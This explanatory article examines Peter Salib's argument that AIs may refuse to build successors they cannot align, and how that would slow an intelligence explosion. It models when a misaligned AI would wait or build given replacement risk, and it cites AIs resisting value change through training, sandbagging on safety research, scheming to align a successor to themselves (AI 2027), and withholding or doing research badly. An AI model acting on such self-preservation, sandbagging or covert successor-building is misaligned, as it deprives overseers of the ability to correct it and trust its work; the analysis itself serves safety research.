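# How AI reluctance to build successors would affect the speed of an intelligence explosion and the time humans have to detect misalignment

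## Why an AI might not want to build a more capable successor

An intelligence explosion is a period of accelerating progress in artificial intelligence (AI) caused by AI systems doing the research that produces better AI systems. An AI able to build a more capable successor might choose not to, although most accounts of an intelligence explosion assume that it would. If the AI could not make the successor share its goals, it would be creating a rival stronger than itself, which gives it a reason to hold back. If AIs did hold back, an intelligence explosion could start later, run more slowly or stall, and people might gain time to find out whether the AIs have goals that conflict with theirs. No published measurement settles whether AIs would behave this way. The case rests on argument, with some support from economic models and experiments on much simpler systems.

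### Good's argument and the laboratory loop

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human. Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) spells out a step that Good only implied, which is that the process can repeat: one AI creates a second, which creates a third, and so on.

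Economists have since questioned whether an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. The models in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) show that it may not if new ideas become harder to find or if part of the research process becomes a bottleneck. The paper also reserves the term for an extreme case, in which AI capabilities reach infinity in finite time. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) requires only that the self-improvement loop be strong enough to accelerate progress without growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. This second definition is more useful for thinking about reluctant AIs, because withholding research effort would slow progress whether or not capabilities were on course to reach infinity.

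An AI laboratory can form the loop Good described without any model rewriting its own code. Its engineers use the current model to write software and run experiments, and they use the results to train a new model. The new model then takes over the work and does it better, or does more of it. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* separates two channels in this loop. Gains in capability let AI perform a larger share of research tasks, while gains in efficiency let the same amount of computing power supply more research labour. AI companies already report that AI speeds up their research.

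A *successor* is any more capable AI that an existing AI builds, helps to build, or becomes by changing itself. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Jack Clark of the AI company Anthropic put the chance at 60% or more that, by the end of 2028, some AI will be powerful enough that it could plausibly build its own successor with no human involved. This is one insider's judgment from public information, and he said he reached it reluctantly. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) discusses the same prospect. Clark co-wrote it with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, among others.

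*Takeoff speed* usually means how quickly AI would go from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. It matters because a fast takeoff could outpace other things that have to keep up with AI. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists technical safety research, deliberation inside the company, and society's ability to understand and respond.

### The standard view: almost any goal is better served by more capability

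Keeping pace would matter less if everyone could be sure what the AIs were trying to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes alignment as the problem of building machines that faithfully try to do what we want. A *misaligned* AI has goals that conflict with those of its builder. The builder is usually a group of people, but the definition also applies when the builder is another AI.

The standard argument for expecting self-improvement does not depend on an AI's particular goals. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes the "instrumental convergence hypothesis", which it traces to a 2008 paper by Omohundro. It holds that certain intermediate goals help with a very wide range of final goals. For example, an AI that must run a company or make progress in AI research will do better if it stays in operation and has plenty of resources, even if it does not fear shutdown or want power for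 its own sake.

Becoming more capable looks like another of these intermediate goals. If Anyone Builds It's *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?* argues that whatever you want, you can probably achieve it better if you first make yourself smarter, so AIs able to improve themselves probably will. A first improvement makes a second one easier, so this reasoning also leads to Good's intelligence explosion, driven here by the AI's own goals.

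### Salib's reply

Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, applied this reasoning to AIs themselves in a 2023 working paper, *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*. Lawfare published a version in May 2024. Salib writes about what AIs fear or want, but notes that readers can take these words as metaphors. His argument requires only that AI systems pursue complex plans and so act as if they had fears and wants.

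In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve*, Salib (2024) accepts the usual premises for thinking that advanced AI endangers humans. These include instrumental convergence and the orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of capability is compatible with any set of goals. Both premises still apply when the builder of the powerful system is itself an AI. Suppose an AI with the job of making paper clips builds a stronger AI to collect the world's steel. When the steel collector starts to dismantle the hardware that the paper-clip AI runs on, the paper-clip AI tries to switch it off. The steel collector destroys the paper-clip AI because it cannot collect steel if it is switched off.

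The remaining premise is that alignment is hard. Salib spends much of his paper explaining why an AI could not align its successor just by copying over its *objective function*, the formula that scores its behaviour during training. Having this formula to copy might seem to give an AI an advantage over humans, whose goals are vague and hard to write down.

His example concerns two systems, AI1 and a more capable successor, AI2. In the simplest case, AI1 gives AI2 a copy of its own objective function, which rewards a system for each paper clip it produces. AI2 is then rewarded only for the clips it makes itself. Both systems need metal, so AI1 has created a stronger competitor for it. AI1 could avoid this by having both systems share a single stored function that gives them the same score, or by retraining itself to become AI2.

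The remaining problem comes from what each system learned. People trained AI1 to make paper clips, but training also rewarded whatever reliably accompanied making them, such as bending metal into the right shape. AI1 may therefore have come to value bending metal and to care nothing for a plastic paper clip, even though a plastic clip would satisfy the objective function. Now AI1 trains AI2 on the same function. Because AI2 is supposed to be more capable, it has to find better methods than AI1 did, and it discovers that casting clips is more efficient than bending them. The function rewards casting highly, and AI2 comes to value casting above everything else.

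AI2 makes more paper clips, so it succeeds by the objective function, but it will divert metal from bending to casting, which is a disaster by AI1's values. AI1 would therefore have reason to stop AI2. AI2 could foresee this and would have reason to destroy AI1 first. Salib concludes that AI1 is better off not creating AI2. In a shorter version for the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers, Salib made the same point with an AI1 that values collecting steel and an AI2 that discovers aluminium.

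### Why copying the objective does not copy the goals

Researchers call the underlying phenomenon *goal misgeneralization*, in which an AI learns during training to pursue goals that correlate with the one its objective function defines but differ from it. Salib's best-known illustration is humans. Natural selection favours reproductive fitness, yet people care about food and sex, which promoted fitness in the past. Learning about evolution has not changed these priorities, and few people would agree to starve in exchange for descendants who were 20% more fertile.

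Experimenters have also produced the effect in small AI systems. Salib describes an agent that earned reward for opening chests in a virtual world, where each chest used up a key. Chests always outnumbered keys during training, so collecting every key was the right policy. The experimenters then put the agent in a world with twice as many keys as chests. It still gathered every key before opening the last chest, even though half the keys were now useless. It had learned to value keys at least as much as chests. The experiment is good evidence that correct reward can produce the wrong goal. It does not show whether an AI would notice this danger in its own successor and refuse to build it, because an agent this simple does not know that it has goals.

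Salib gives three reasons to expect misgeneralization as the normal result in capable systems:

- Many goals correlate with the intended one in training, so the first rewards will probably reinforce one of those, and later training tends to build on what is already there.
- Capable systems make plans, and it is far easier to plan around something concrete such as food than around something abstract such as fitness.
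- Developers discard systems that openly chase the reward signal itself, for example by tampering with it, and this selects against direct pursuit of the objective.

AI1 would thus have to copy its learned goals, rather than its objective function, into its successor. But training spreads those goals across billions of parameters, and Salib wrote in 2024 that nobody knew how to read them out, so AI1 would face the same obstacle as human researchers.

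Some forum readers objected that an AI could change itself in small steps, check the result each time, and go back to a backup if its values had shifted. Salib replied that the changed AI would want to keep its new goals, so it would not restore the backup. He allowed that an AI might detect a shift just before it happened, but doubted it could do this without being able to interpret its own parameters. His reply is less convincing if the AI can have a separate, unchanged system do the checking. Making copies or adding faster hardware may also be safer than retraining, though Salib sees some danger in those too.

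### How strong a reason this is

*Successor alignment* is the problem of making a successor share the goals of the AI that builds it. An AI that had solved this problem would have no reason to hold back for fear that its successor would have different goals. This would not be purely good for humans, because a misaligned AI could then pass its goals on. Researchers already test whether language models are inclined to do this. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) includes a question that a language model wrote based on the scenario *AI 2027*. The question gives the model being tested the option of aligning its successor to its own values while making the successor look compliant to evaluators. A model that picks this option has stated a preference but has not shown that it could act on it successfully.

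For an AI that has not solved successor alignment, the danger is a reason against building and may not be a decisive one. Let W stand for what the AI expects to achieve, by its own standards, if it builds nothing. Let S be what it expects with a successor that shares its goals, M what it expects with one that does not, and p the probability of getting the first kind. Building then pays only if

p × S + (1 − p) × M > W.

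If, for illustration, W = 1, S = 5 and M = 0, the AI would build a successor once its chance of success exceeded 20%, even if failure was more likely than success. An AI with worse prospects if it waited would accept an even lower chance of success. An AI that cares only about finishing its present task might not care what a successor did afterwards, and the argument would then give it no reason not to build one.

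Salib concludes that self-improvement is "somewhat unlikely". This depends on two further claims, that AIs will probably be able to see the danger before they can remove it and that they can resist improvement collectively. From these claims he also predicts that progress will level off near human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. A short forum post, *If Alignment is Hard, then so is Self-Improvement*, goes further and calls a misaligned fast takeoff impossible unless someone builds an AI that is both misaligned and able to solve alignment. "Impossible" is too strong because, under the inequality, even an AI that understood the risk perfectly might decide to take it.

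### Earlier versions of the argument

The economist Joshua Gans reached a related result in *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (2018), which models an economy where a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one owns. In this model, an agent that switches on an AI has a control problem when the AI has different interests from the agent, is stronger than the agent, and wants more resources than the agent and everyone weaker than the agent have combined.

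Gans assumed that an AI can improve itself only by using other AIs with targeted goals, and that gaining power takes an AI specialised in gaining power. A paper-clip AI with no power of its own would never switch on such a specialist, because the specialist would spend every available resource on gaining more power and leave nothing for paper clips. If it leaves the specialist off, the paper-clip AI can make at least some clips. But it would switch on an AI specialised in research, because a research AI in the model cannot seize anything. Reluctance in Gans's model therefore limits the pursuit of power but not research. Salib's argument applies more broadly because he considers nearly any large gain in capability a danger to the AI that brings it about.

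Salib praises the paper but calls two of its assumptions highly debatable. The first is that an AI could improve itself only by creating narrower models specialised in accumulating power, and the second is that it could not solve the alignment problem. Gans had raised both issues himself. He argued that a specialist ordered to hand over its gains might never be certain that its work was finished, and would keep accumulating. He also wrote that he could not answer in his paper whether a single AI could improve while binding itself to its original goals.

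That open question is central to agent theory, the study of how goal-directed systems reason. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that has full control over the design of a successor much more intelligent than itself. The initial agent may not understand its own goals well enough to write them down for the successor. It also wants the successor to learn things and use skills that it lacks, so it has to trust decisions it cannot predict. Demski and Garrabrant see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares your goals and keeping your own goals the same over time. If they are right, an AI that modified itself instead of building a successor would face the same problem. Their survey covers obstacles to a theory of such agents, but it does not predict that an AI would be deterred by them.

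### What the consequences depend on

If some AIs do hold back, their restraint would slow AI progress, and its effect would depend on four quantities.

The length of the pause would depend on how hard the AI finds it to align its successors. An AI that learned to do this within weeks would hardly change the course of events, but one that found the problem as hard as humans have might hold back for years.

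Much also depends on how much research the pause stops. People in the laboratory decide whether to train the next model. A reluctant AI can withhold its help or do the work badly, but human researchers can carry on without it, using narrow tools that have no goals to protect.

If one company's AIs hold back from building a successor and another's do not, the restraint may change who builds the more capable system without delaying it much. An AI therefore has less to gain from waiting if it expects a rival AI to go ahead.

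Finally, the value of a pause depends on how capable the AIs already are when they stop. If people can still examine and correct them, the pause would give humans time to discover that they are misaligned. AIs that stop only after they can take power from humans and keep it would be dangerous even without a successor.

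## When the pause would begin and what would end it

A *pause* is a period in which an AI could help build a successor but holds back. It cannot begin until the AI is good enough at AI research for its help to matter and understands why a successor might endanger it. It ends when the AI learns how to build a successor that shares its goals, or when it judges that waiting longer is worse than risking building one. Salib judges how long the pause would last mainly from the order in which AIs would acquire these abilities.

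### Six possible orders

Salib's argument depends on three capabilities. The first is improving AI, whether by building a new system or by changing oneself. The second is recognising the risk, which requires an AI to know that it has goals and that a stronger system might have different ones. The third is aligning an improved system. An AI without the first capability has no decision to make. An AI that has it will go ahead if it sees no risk or knows how to align the result.

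If no two capabilities arrive at the same time, they can appear in six orders. The danger ratings below are Salib's initial ones, before he considers how likely each order is.

| Order of appearance | What Salib expects | Danger to humans | Would an AI able to improve AI hold back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Improve, recognise, align | Some improvement, then a stop until the AI solves alignment | Moderate | Yes, once it recognises the risk |
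| 2. Improve, align, recognise | Improvement to the limit without a stop | High | No |
| 3. Recognise, improve, align | No improvement until the AI can both improve and align | Low | Yes, from the start |
| 4. Recognise, align, improve | No improvement until the AI can both improve and align | Low | No, because it can already align a successor |
| 5. Align, recognise, improve | Improvement to the limit as soon as it is possible | High | No |
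| 6. Align, improve, recognise | Improvement to the limit as soon as it is possible | High | No |

The last column applies the definition of a pause given above, which is narrower than Salib's. He also speaks of an initial pause in the fourth order, but there the AI is waiting until it is able to improve AI, and by then it has nothing to fear. Only the first and third orders make an able AI hold back. In both, the length of the pause is

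date of alignment − the later of (date of improvement, date of recognition).

Salib adds that an AI that stops at a lower level of capability will probably stay stuck for longer, because it is less able to solve the alignment problem. The pause should therefore be longer in the third order than in the first, where the AI has already improved itself before it stops. He thinks the pause could last indefinitely if alignment is much harder than the other two problems.

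He considers the third order by far the most likely, because he expects AIs to solve easier problems first, and he ranks recognition as the easiest of the three problems and alignment as the hardest.

### Whether AIs would recognise the danger first

An AI that tries to improve itself must have some idea of what it is trying to get better at, and must understand that a more capable system may find unexpected ways of reaching its goals. According to Salib, that is nearly everything it needs to see the danger. To improve AI, it must also push machine learning beyond the state of the art, which is much harder. Recognizing the danger requires only part of what improving AI requires, so it should come earlier.

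The evidence he had in 2024 fits this ranking. Most people can follow the argument that a powerful AI might turn on its makers (he cites the audience of *Terminator 2*), but very few can advance the state of the art in AI. The language model GPT-4 could also explain the argument, including the version in which one AI threatens another, but it was not yet very good at machine learning research.

*Benevolent Schemers and Where to Find Them* (N8 Programs, 2026) collects cases in which more recent language models seem to reason about how training will change them. GLM-5.3 worried that dishonest shortcuts "could poison training data" and lead to misgeneralisation later. Fable 5.2 reportedly tried to steer its training to preserve its values. If this reading of the cases is correct, some models already treat a change in their values as something to prevent, which is the core of what Salib means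 by recognition. Recognition need not lead to a pause, however. GLM-5.3 also reasoned that training must not reinforce resistance to shutdown, so its concern about future models made it more cooperative with people.

Understanding an argument is often not enough to make someone act on it. Many people who build AI understand the risk and keep building it, partly because they expect rivals to do so. A language model might likewise explain the danger of successors when asked, then spend the next hour fixing the code that trains one without connecting the two.

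Salib's ranking also covers only deliberate self-improvement by an AI with a model of its own goals. Engineers could train a system to be excellent at machine learning research without rewarding it for thinking about itself. Salib acknowledges that people might use such narrow systems to improve AI and calls this a serious danger, but he does not count it as self-improvement. Whether it counts does not affect the speed of an intelligence explosion, because the successor is built either way.

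Salib thinks the result would still resemble the third order even if an AI recognised the risk late. Nearly all humans can recognise the risk, so an AI should be able to by the time it reaches roughly human ability, and it would stop there. This assumes that an AI with human-level research skills also has a human-level understanding of its own situation.

### Whether alignment would come last

The argument that alignment will be solved last is that aligned AI is, as far as anyone knows, a rare kind of capable AI. A researcher looking for it will come across many methods that make AI more capable without making it aligned, so the ability to improve AI will probably come first.

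Salib has a second argument to reassure readers who doubt this ranking. If alignment arrived before improvement, as in the fourth, fifth and sixth orders, it would have to be the easier problem. People can already improve AI, so they should soon be able to align it too, and those orders would be good news. Alignment could come before recognition only if it tended to happen without anyone trying. Salib finds it hard to see why AIs would automatically take on whatever values their builder had. He thinks it at least as likely that capable AIs would converge on moral truths, which might suit humans.

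The second argument works only if alignment is about equally hard for humans and AIs. If AIs find it much easier, they could solve it before or soon after they become able to improve AI, while human researchers remain stuck. The dangerous orderings would then be likely, and humans would have no advantage to offset them.

Another objection is that AI abilities do not arrive in order of difficulty. Salib's ranking depends on a single scale of general capability, and he admits there may not be one. He defends the ranking by arguing that each GPT version from GPT-2 to GPT-4 was better than the last at many tasks and worse at few or none. He sets aside chess engines and protein-folding systems as exceptions because he expects self-improvement to come from general systems.

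Steady progress on every task doesn't by itself support the ranking, because an AI's abilities could all improve together and still pass the important thresholds in a different order than a human's would. A model could write better training code than any engineer and still be poor at judging what a finished model values. Alignment may itself be several abilities. An AI might be very good at correcting faults that a test can measure but bad at finding faults that no test covers, and then the pause would have no single end date.

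The economics blogger Nicholas Decker rejects the distinction between alignment and capabilities research. In a passage quoted in Astral Codex Ten's *Nicholas Decker In Hell*, he describes alignment research as "simply capabilities research" and compares it to aviation safety, where engineers discover metal fatigue and then require inspections. He was criticising *AI 2040*, a proposal to pause AI at a high level of capability while AIs research alignment, but his argument also applies to an AI that chooses to pause. If people learn to align systems only by working with them, an AI that stopped building would learn little by waiting. And if alignment comes along with capability, the AI would have little reason to stop.

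Astral Codex Ten replies with a story in which slow-witted demons enslave Decker and beat him whenever he makes a mistake or tries to escape, until he learns to do neither. They then plan to make a million super-strong copies of him, and a demon tells him it is not worried about a revolt. Decker's obedience was real, but the demons produced it while he was weak, so they can infer little from it about what a million strong copies would do. An AI that judged a successor by its behaviour in early tests would be in the same position as the demons.

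Some researchers have become more optimistic about aligning AI to humans. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work. David Dalrymple, a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, now puts the chance that AI causes human extinction at 5–8% even if alignment makes no further progress, down from 40–50%. Optimists point out that language models pick up an understanding of human values from the text they train on. Progress has also been gradual enough for researchers to make mistakes on one model and correct them on the next.

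Neither advantage carries over fully to an AI that wants to align a successor to itself. Human writing contains a great deal about human values but nothing about the odd goals a particular model happened to learn, so training a successor on it would help the AI only to the extent that the AI shares human values. Learning from mistakes would also be harder, because a company can train, test and discard models openly, while an AI working against the company's wishes must hide every attempt.

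The optimists may also be wrong about future systems that are harder to align. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document written for colleagues at Anthropic, evhub (2025) considers most current language models well aligned. He still thinks it very possible that alignment will turn out to be as difficult as the Apollo programme, and sees little evidence against this. A problem that difficult could take human researchers years, though it would not necessarily take AIs as long.

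### Why alignment might be easier for AIs

frmsaul (2026), in *Alignment might be hard for us and easy for them*, accepts that AIs might refuse to build successors for the reason Salib gives, but can easily imagine that they would go ahead. One way this could happen is if machine values are "wider" than human values. People are comfortable only within a narrow range of temperatures, while robots can operate across a much larger one, and the same may be true of values. frmsaul's example is a future that has almost everything people care about, except that everyone is living the same simulated life. To most people that would be a dreadful outcome, so a system that got human values slightly wrong could be a catastrophe. An AI with wider values would lose less from an error of the same size.

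This could considerably affect the decision to build. The AI in the earlier example, which valued its present prospects at 1 and an aligned successor at 5, would build only if its chance of success were above 20%. If a near miss were still worth 0.5 to it, about 11% would be enough. If a near miss were worth more than 1, it should build whatever the odds. But frmsaul suggests only a possibility and gives no evidence that AIs have such values. Salib's paper-clip AI has very narrow values, since it cares about bending metal and gains nothing from a successor that casts it.

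A simple goal may also be easier to pass on than a complicated one, because it has fewer parts to get wrong and a builder can more easily check whether a successor is pursuing it. Simplicity does not prevent goal misgeneralization, though. The agent that hoarded useless keys had trained on a simple reward for opening chests. An AI's learned goals are also unlikely to be simple. Salib doubts that they would look as coherent to humans as a love of bending metal.

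An AI with complicated goals might build a successor with one simple task, such as protecting the AI and collecting resources for it, instead of trying to copy its goals. The AI would then have to keep a much stronger successor obedient, which is the problem human developers face with AI.

AIs could do alignment research faster than people and in large numbers. They could also experiment on their own copies, which would have no motive to deceive them if the copies shared their goals and those goals did not refer to one particular copy. Human researchers cannot assume that the model they are studying is cooperating. These advantages would speed up the research, but the AIs would still need to understand how a trained system stores its goals.

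The website If Anyone Builds It, which accompanies a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, predicts that AIs will eventually reach that understanding. It acknowledges that today's AIs know no more about their *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts, than people know about their neurons. Smarter AIs might learn to edit their weights or design a new kind of AI that is easier to understand. The site predicts that AIs will improve themselves once they can do either.

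Much of this is compatible with Salib's view. An AI that understood its weights well enough to change itself freely would have most of what it needs to align a successor. Yudkowsky and Soares's site describes what AIs would do from that point on, while Salib is concerned with the period before it, when an AI can already train a stronger system but cannot yet tell what that system will want. They disagree about how long that period would last and whether AIs would hold off on building successors until it ended.

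The site also suggests why some AIs might not want to keep their current goals. An AI will fix whatever it sees as its own flaws, and on reflection it might decide that it would rather have different goals. Someone sliding into drug addiction changes himself step by step in much the same way, and may never be willing to turn back. An AI that welcomed changes in its goals would regard fewer possible successors as failures, so it would have less reason to pause.

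### The choice between waiting and building

An AI that has not solved alignment can build a successor now or work on the problem first. Let p be its chance of aligning a successor if it builds now, and q its chance if it waits. Let h be the *replacement risk*, the chance that its developers retire or retrain it, or that another system overtakes it, before it can act. Suppose that success is worth 1 and that a failed successor and replacement are both worth nothing. Building now is then worth p. Waiting is worth (1 − h) × q, because the AI must survive the wait to use its better odds. It waits only if

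(1 − h) × q > p.

Suppose p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, so that building now is worth 0.4. If the replacement risk is 0.2, waiting is worth 0.48 and the AI waits. If the risk is 0.4, waiting is worth 0.36 and the AI builds, even though its successor is more likely than not to be misaligned. The two options are equally good when the risk is 1 − p/q, which is one third here.

This simple version leaves out what the AI is already achieving. Let w be the value of what it would accomplish during the wait but lose by building at once. The condition becomes w + (1 − h) × q > p. At a replacement risk of 0.4, a w of just over 0.04 is enough to make the AI wait. An AI that waits can also still decide never to build. If its alignment research goes badly, it can stay as it is, which it could not do once a hostile successor existed.

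The AI may not lose everything by being replaced, either, if the developers' next model shares some of its goals. If that model is worth r to the AI, waiting is now worth (1 − h) × q + h × r. With a replacement risk of 0.4, the AI should wait if r is above 0.1, so a replacement with even a little in common with the AI can remove its reason to hurry. Relatedly, Salib says that an AI might gladly accept being superseded by a system perfectly aligned to its highest priorities.

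By the same reasoning, a failed successor may be worth something too. Call its value m. The AI then waits if

(1 − h) × q + h × (r − m)/(1 − m) > p.

If r and m are equal, the added term disappears and the original condition applies again. The prospect of a tolerable replacement encourages an AI to wait only if it would prefer that replacement to its own failed attempt at a successor. An AI whose goals are close to its developers' probably would, since the developers are trying to give the next model much the same goals. An AI with very different goals has no such reassurance, so the risk of replacement puts the most pressure to build successors on the AIs that people least want building them.

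An AI can also reconsider its choice later. Suppose it faces a 5% chance of replacement each month. Waiting one more month is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of success by slightly more than 5% of its current level, for example from 40% to over 42.1%. The accumulated risk reaches one third after just under eight months, which is enough to cancel the benefit of going from p = 0.4 to q = 0.6. An AI that needed a year to make that improvement would do better to build immediately. The pause can thus end while alignment is still unsolved, because progress on it has become too slow to justify the risk of waiting.

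### What replacement risk looks like in practice

Developers replace their models, and Salib expects them to stop spending money on obsolete ones once better ones exist. When a company announces a retirement date in advance, the risk stays low until shortly before that date and then jumps, rather than building gradually as in the example above. A model with six months left gains almost nothing by waiting if its alignment problem needs a year to solve, but waiting can still make sense if the problem is likely to take three months, even when retirement is certain.

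Retirement dates are nevertheless a poor measure of h. They usually mark when customers lose access to a model, but the company may keep using it internally or store its weights. Retirement is less final if the AI expects someone to run it again. Developers can also change a model's goals by retraining it long before its retirement date, and an AI that cares about its present goals would count that as replacement even if the product kept its name.

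The pause also depends on what the AI wants to preserve. A model whose goal refers to the model itself, such as maximising the metal that it bends, loses everything when it stops running, while a model that only wants metal bent can still get what it wants if later models do the bending. Salib expects self-referential goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does itself. If he is right, many AIs would see retirement as a serious loss, and their pauses would be shorter than his argument suggests.

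Developers therefore have some influence over the pause. A company could lower h and make it easier for a worried AI to wait by keeping old models available or giving them good reason to expect acceptable successors. Frequent retraining and short service lives would encourage the AI to gamble early.

### How errors add up over generations

An intelligence explosion involves a chain of successors, and each AI has to align the next. If each generation succeeds with probability 95%, the original goals have about a 60% chance (0.95^10) of surviving ten generations and a less than 50% chance of surviving fourteen. A 90% chance of surviving ten would require about 99% reliability at each step.

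An AI that cares about the end of the chain should therefore be willing to wait much longer than one that considers only the next model. Suppose that waiting would raise its reliability from 95% to 99%. For a single successor, that improvement justifies a replacement risk of only about 4%. Over ten generations, waiting raises the chance of success from about 60% to about 90%, which justifies a risk of about one third.

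The calculation treats the generations as independent, but they might not be. A method that works once may keep working, and later generations should be more skilled at alignment, though the systems they have to align will also be more capable. The first AI also doesn't have to commit to ten generations, because a successor that shares its goals will share its caution and can decide not to build the next one.

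Goals can also drift without a clear failure at any one step. Everitt and colleagues proved that a perfectly rational agent that can rewrite itself keeps its goals, as long as it judges every change by its current goals. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) analysed what happens when such an agent has one of four small flaws. It could choose slightly worse actions than the best available, be slightly wrong about what people value, hold slightly wrong beliefs about its environment, or discount the future at slightly the wrong rate.

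They proved that only the first kind of error can grow over time. In their model the agent gains between 0 and 1 at every step and multiplies the value of each later step by a further discount factor, γ, so the most it can obtain is 1/(1 − γ). An agent that chooses slightly badly can, after t steps in which it might have modified itself, lose up to

min(ε/γ^(t−1), 1/(1 − γ)).

With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the agent can obtain at most 10. Its possible loss is 0.01 at the first step, about 1.7 at the fiftieth, and the full 10 from the sixty-seventh onward. If the agent's only error is a wrong idea of what people value, its possible loss is 2ε/(1 − γ), or 0.2, however long it runs. The formulas hold only up to a constant factor, so the exact figures matter less than the contrast between a loss that grows with time and one that doesn't.

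Because the agents discount future outcomes, a disaster at the sixty-seventh step has almost no weight at the first, so an agent that tolerates very small mistakes may accept a change to itself that leads to the disaster. But an agent that always chooses the action it believes is best will reject any change it expects to make things worse, even if some of its beliefs are slightly wrong.

Tětek and colleagues calculated worst cases for an agent with unlimited power to modify itself and no human able to correct it. They do not claim that real systems would deteriorate this quickly. An AI that understood their result would have one more reason to avoid changing itself. But the dangerous error is in the agent's choices, so an AI with that flaw might modify itself when it should wait.

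Experiments so far have been much more limited. In *SAHOO*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) put the language model Qwen3-8B through up to 20 cycles of improvement on each of 189 tasks, split equally among programming, mathematics and truthful question answering. In each cycle, they scored the model's answer and used the feedback to write a prompt for the next attempt, without training a new model. They measured drift by comparing later answers with the first in meaning, vocabulary, format and statistical distribution.

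One procedure, applied to one model, raised the quality of answers by 18.3% in programming and 16.8% in mathematics, but by only 3.8% in truthfulness. All 170 violations of the experiment's constraints occurred in the truthfulness tasks, and 91 were fabrications. Average drift in the three areas was between 0.32 and 0.35, below the alarm threshold of 0.44. It increased at first and levelled off after three to five cycles.

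These drift figures are weak evidence that a model's goals can survive repeated improvement. Sahoo and colleagues stopped a run if drift crossed the threshold, and they did not run the same tasks without safeguards. Their paper gives two incompatible figures, 27.5% and 91.5%, for the share of tasks that converged. More fundamentally, they measured changes in text rather than goals. An answer that goes from wrong to right counts as drift, and a model's goals could change while its style of answer stayed the same. They warn that their method may miss a problem if the original model is already misaligned. That limitation would not matter to an AI checking whether a successor shares its goals, but the AI would still need a way to measure goals.

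### AIs that do alignment research

People have begun to use AIs as alignment researchers, and the results are directly relevant to how long a pause would last. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), a team from the Anthropic Fellows Program had AI agents work on ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy and vulnerability to *jailbreaks* (prompts that get around a model's safeguards). The agents devised training methods and data to improve a model's results on several safety benchmarks at once while largely preserving its general ability.

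The best methods reduced the failures significantly. They also worked on a benchmark the team had held back, in audits of longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one the agents had tried to fix. Twenty-eight experienced researchers worked on the same benchmarks, with a single attempt and up to eight hours to develop a method. They did worse than the agents' best methods. Starting from the researchers' ideas did not improve the agents' results.

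This counts against the view that alignment comes long after everything else, because AIs that still work under human direction have beaten specialists at one part of it. The success on larger models also matters, because an AI that wants to align a successor will have to develop its methods on a weaker system than the one it finally builds. But benchmarks already existed for all ten failures, and the researchers had only one attempt. To align a successor with its own goals, an AI would first need a test for whether another system shared them. It could hardly write one without knowing what its goals were, and Salib argues that it might not know.

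*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) concerns the part of the work for which no such tests exist. It examines a plan in which AI agents do more and more of the research, and each generation helps align the next. Before building a new agent, the researchers and their AIs produce an overall safety assessment. In the version narrated on the podcast LessWrong (Curated & Popular) (2026), this is an estimate of the probability that the next agent is not *scheming* (secretly working against the people in charge).

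The plan could fail because the first agent is scheming and sabotages the research. It could also fail because nobody finds a solution, but then everyone would know. The paper concentrates on a third possibility, in which the research looks convincing but contains errors that neither humans nor agents notice. Parts of alignment research depend on judgments that are hard to check, so people could become confident that the next agent is safe when it is not.

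An AI that did this research on its own behalf would face the same possibilities, but they would affect the pause differently. It would worry less about sabotage if its fellow researchers were copies that shared its goals. If it found no solution, it could keep waiting. Undetected errors would end the pause early, because the AI would build a successor believing it had solved the problem. That successor might share neither the AI's goals nor those of humans.

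A misaligned AI that helped people solve alignment could use the same knowledge to align a successor to itself, since a reliable way of giving a system chosen goals works for whoever chooses them. It might also withhold its best results. N8 Programs cites an OpenAI report on GPT-6 Astra deliberately underperforming on safety research, but does not regard the model as a typical malicious schemer. When an AI does poor work, researchers may find it hard to tell whether the problem is difficult or the AI is holding something back.

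In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and Lifland imagine an AI that does solve the problem for itself. The scenario is fiction, but they tried to make it as accurate a prediction as they could. A company called OpenBrain develops Agent-4, a misaligned AI capable of advanced AI research. The story has two endings, depending on whether the company's oversight committee decides to continue or slow down.

In the scenario summarized by Knowt's *AI 2027* study notes, if the committee carries on, Agent-4 schemes cautiously and aligns its successor, Agent-5, to itself, and humanity eventually becomes extinct. If the committee slows the work down, outside experts join the company's researchers and examine Agent-4 more closely. They find that it has solved *mechanistic interpretability*, the problem of working out what a model's internal parts do, and has been trying to use the solution to pass its own goals to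 the next generation. OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and builds more transparent models instead.

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 has little reason to pause, because it solves successor alignment at about the time it could build Agent-5. This outcome is invented, and *AI 2027* presents itself as only one of many possible futures, so it can't show whether a real AI would manage the same. The story does illustrate how a short pause could still be useful to people. In the slowdown ending, Agent-4 has to do its alignment research on the company's computers, and the experts discover that work before Agent-4 can use it to build a successor.

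## How much of AI development a reluctant AI could hold back

Developers decide when to train a new model, how much computing power to spend on it and which existing models will help. An AI that would rather not have a successor can affect those decisions only through the work it does for the developers and what it tells them. Its reluctance therefore slows development only to the extent that they need its help and cannot get the same help elsewhere. Some improvements would not change the AI's goals, and it would have no reason to hold those back.

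### Refusing, working badly and arguing

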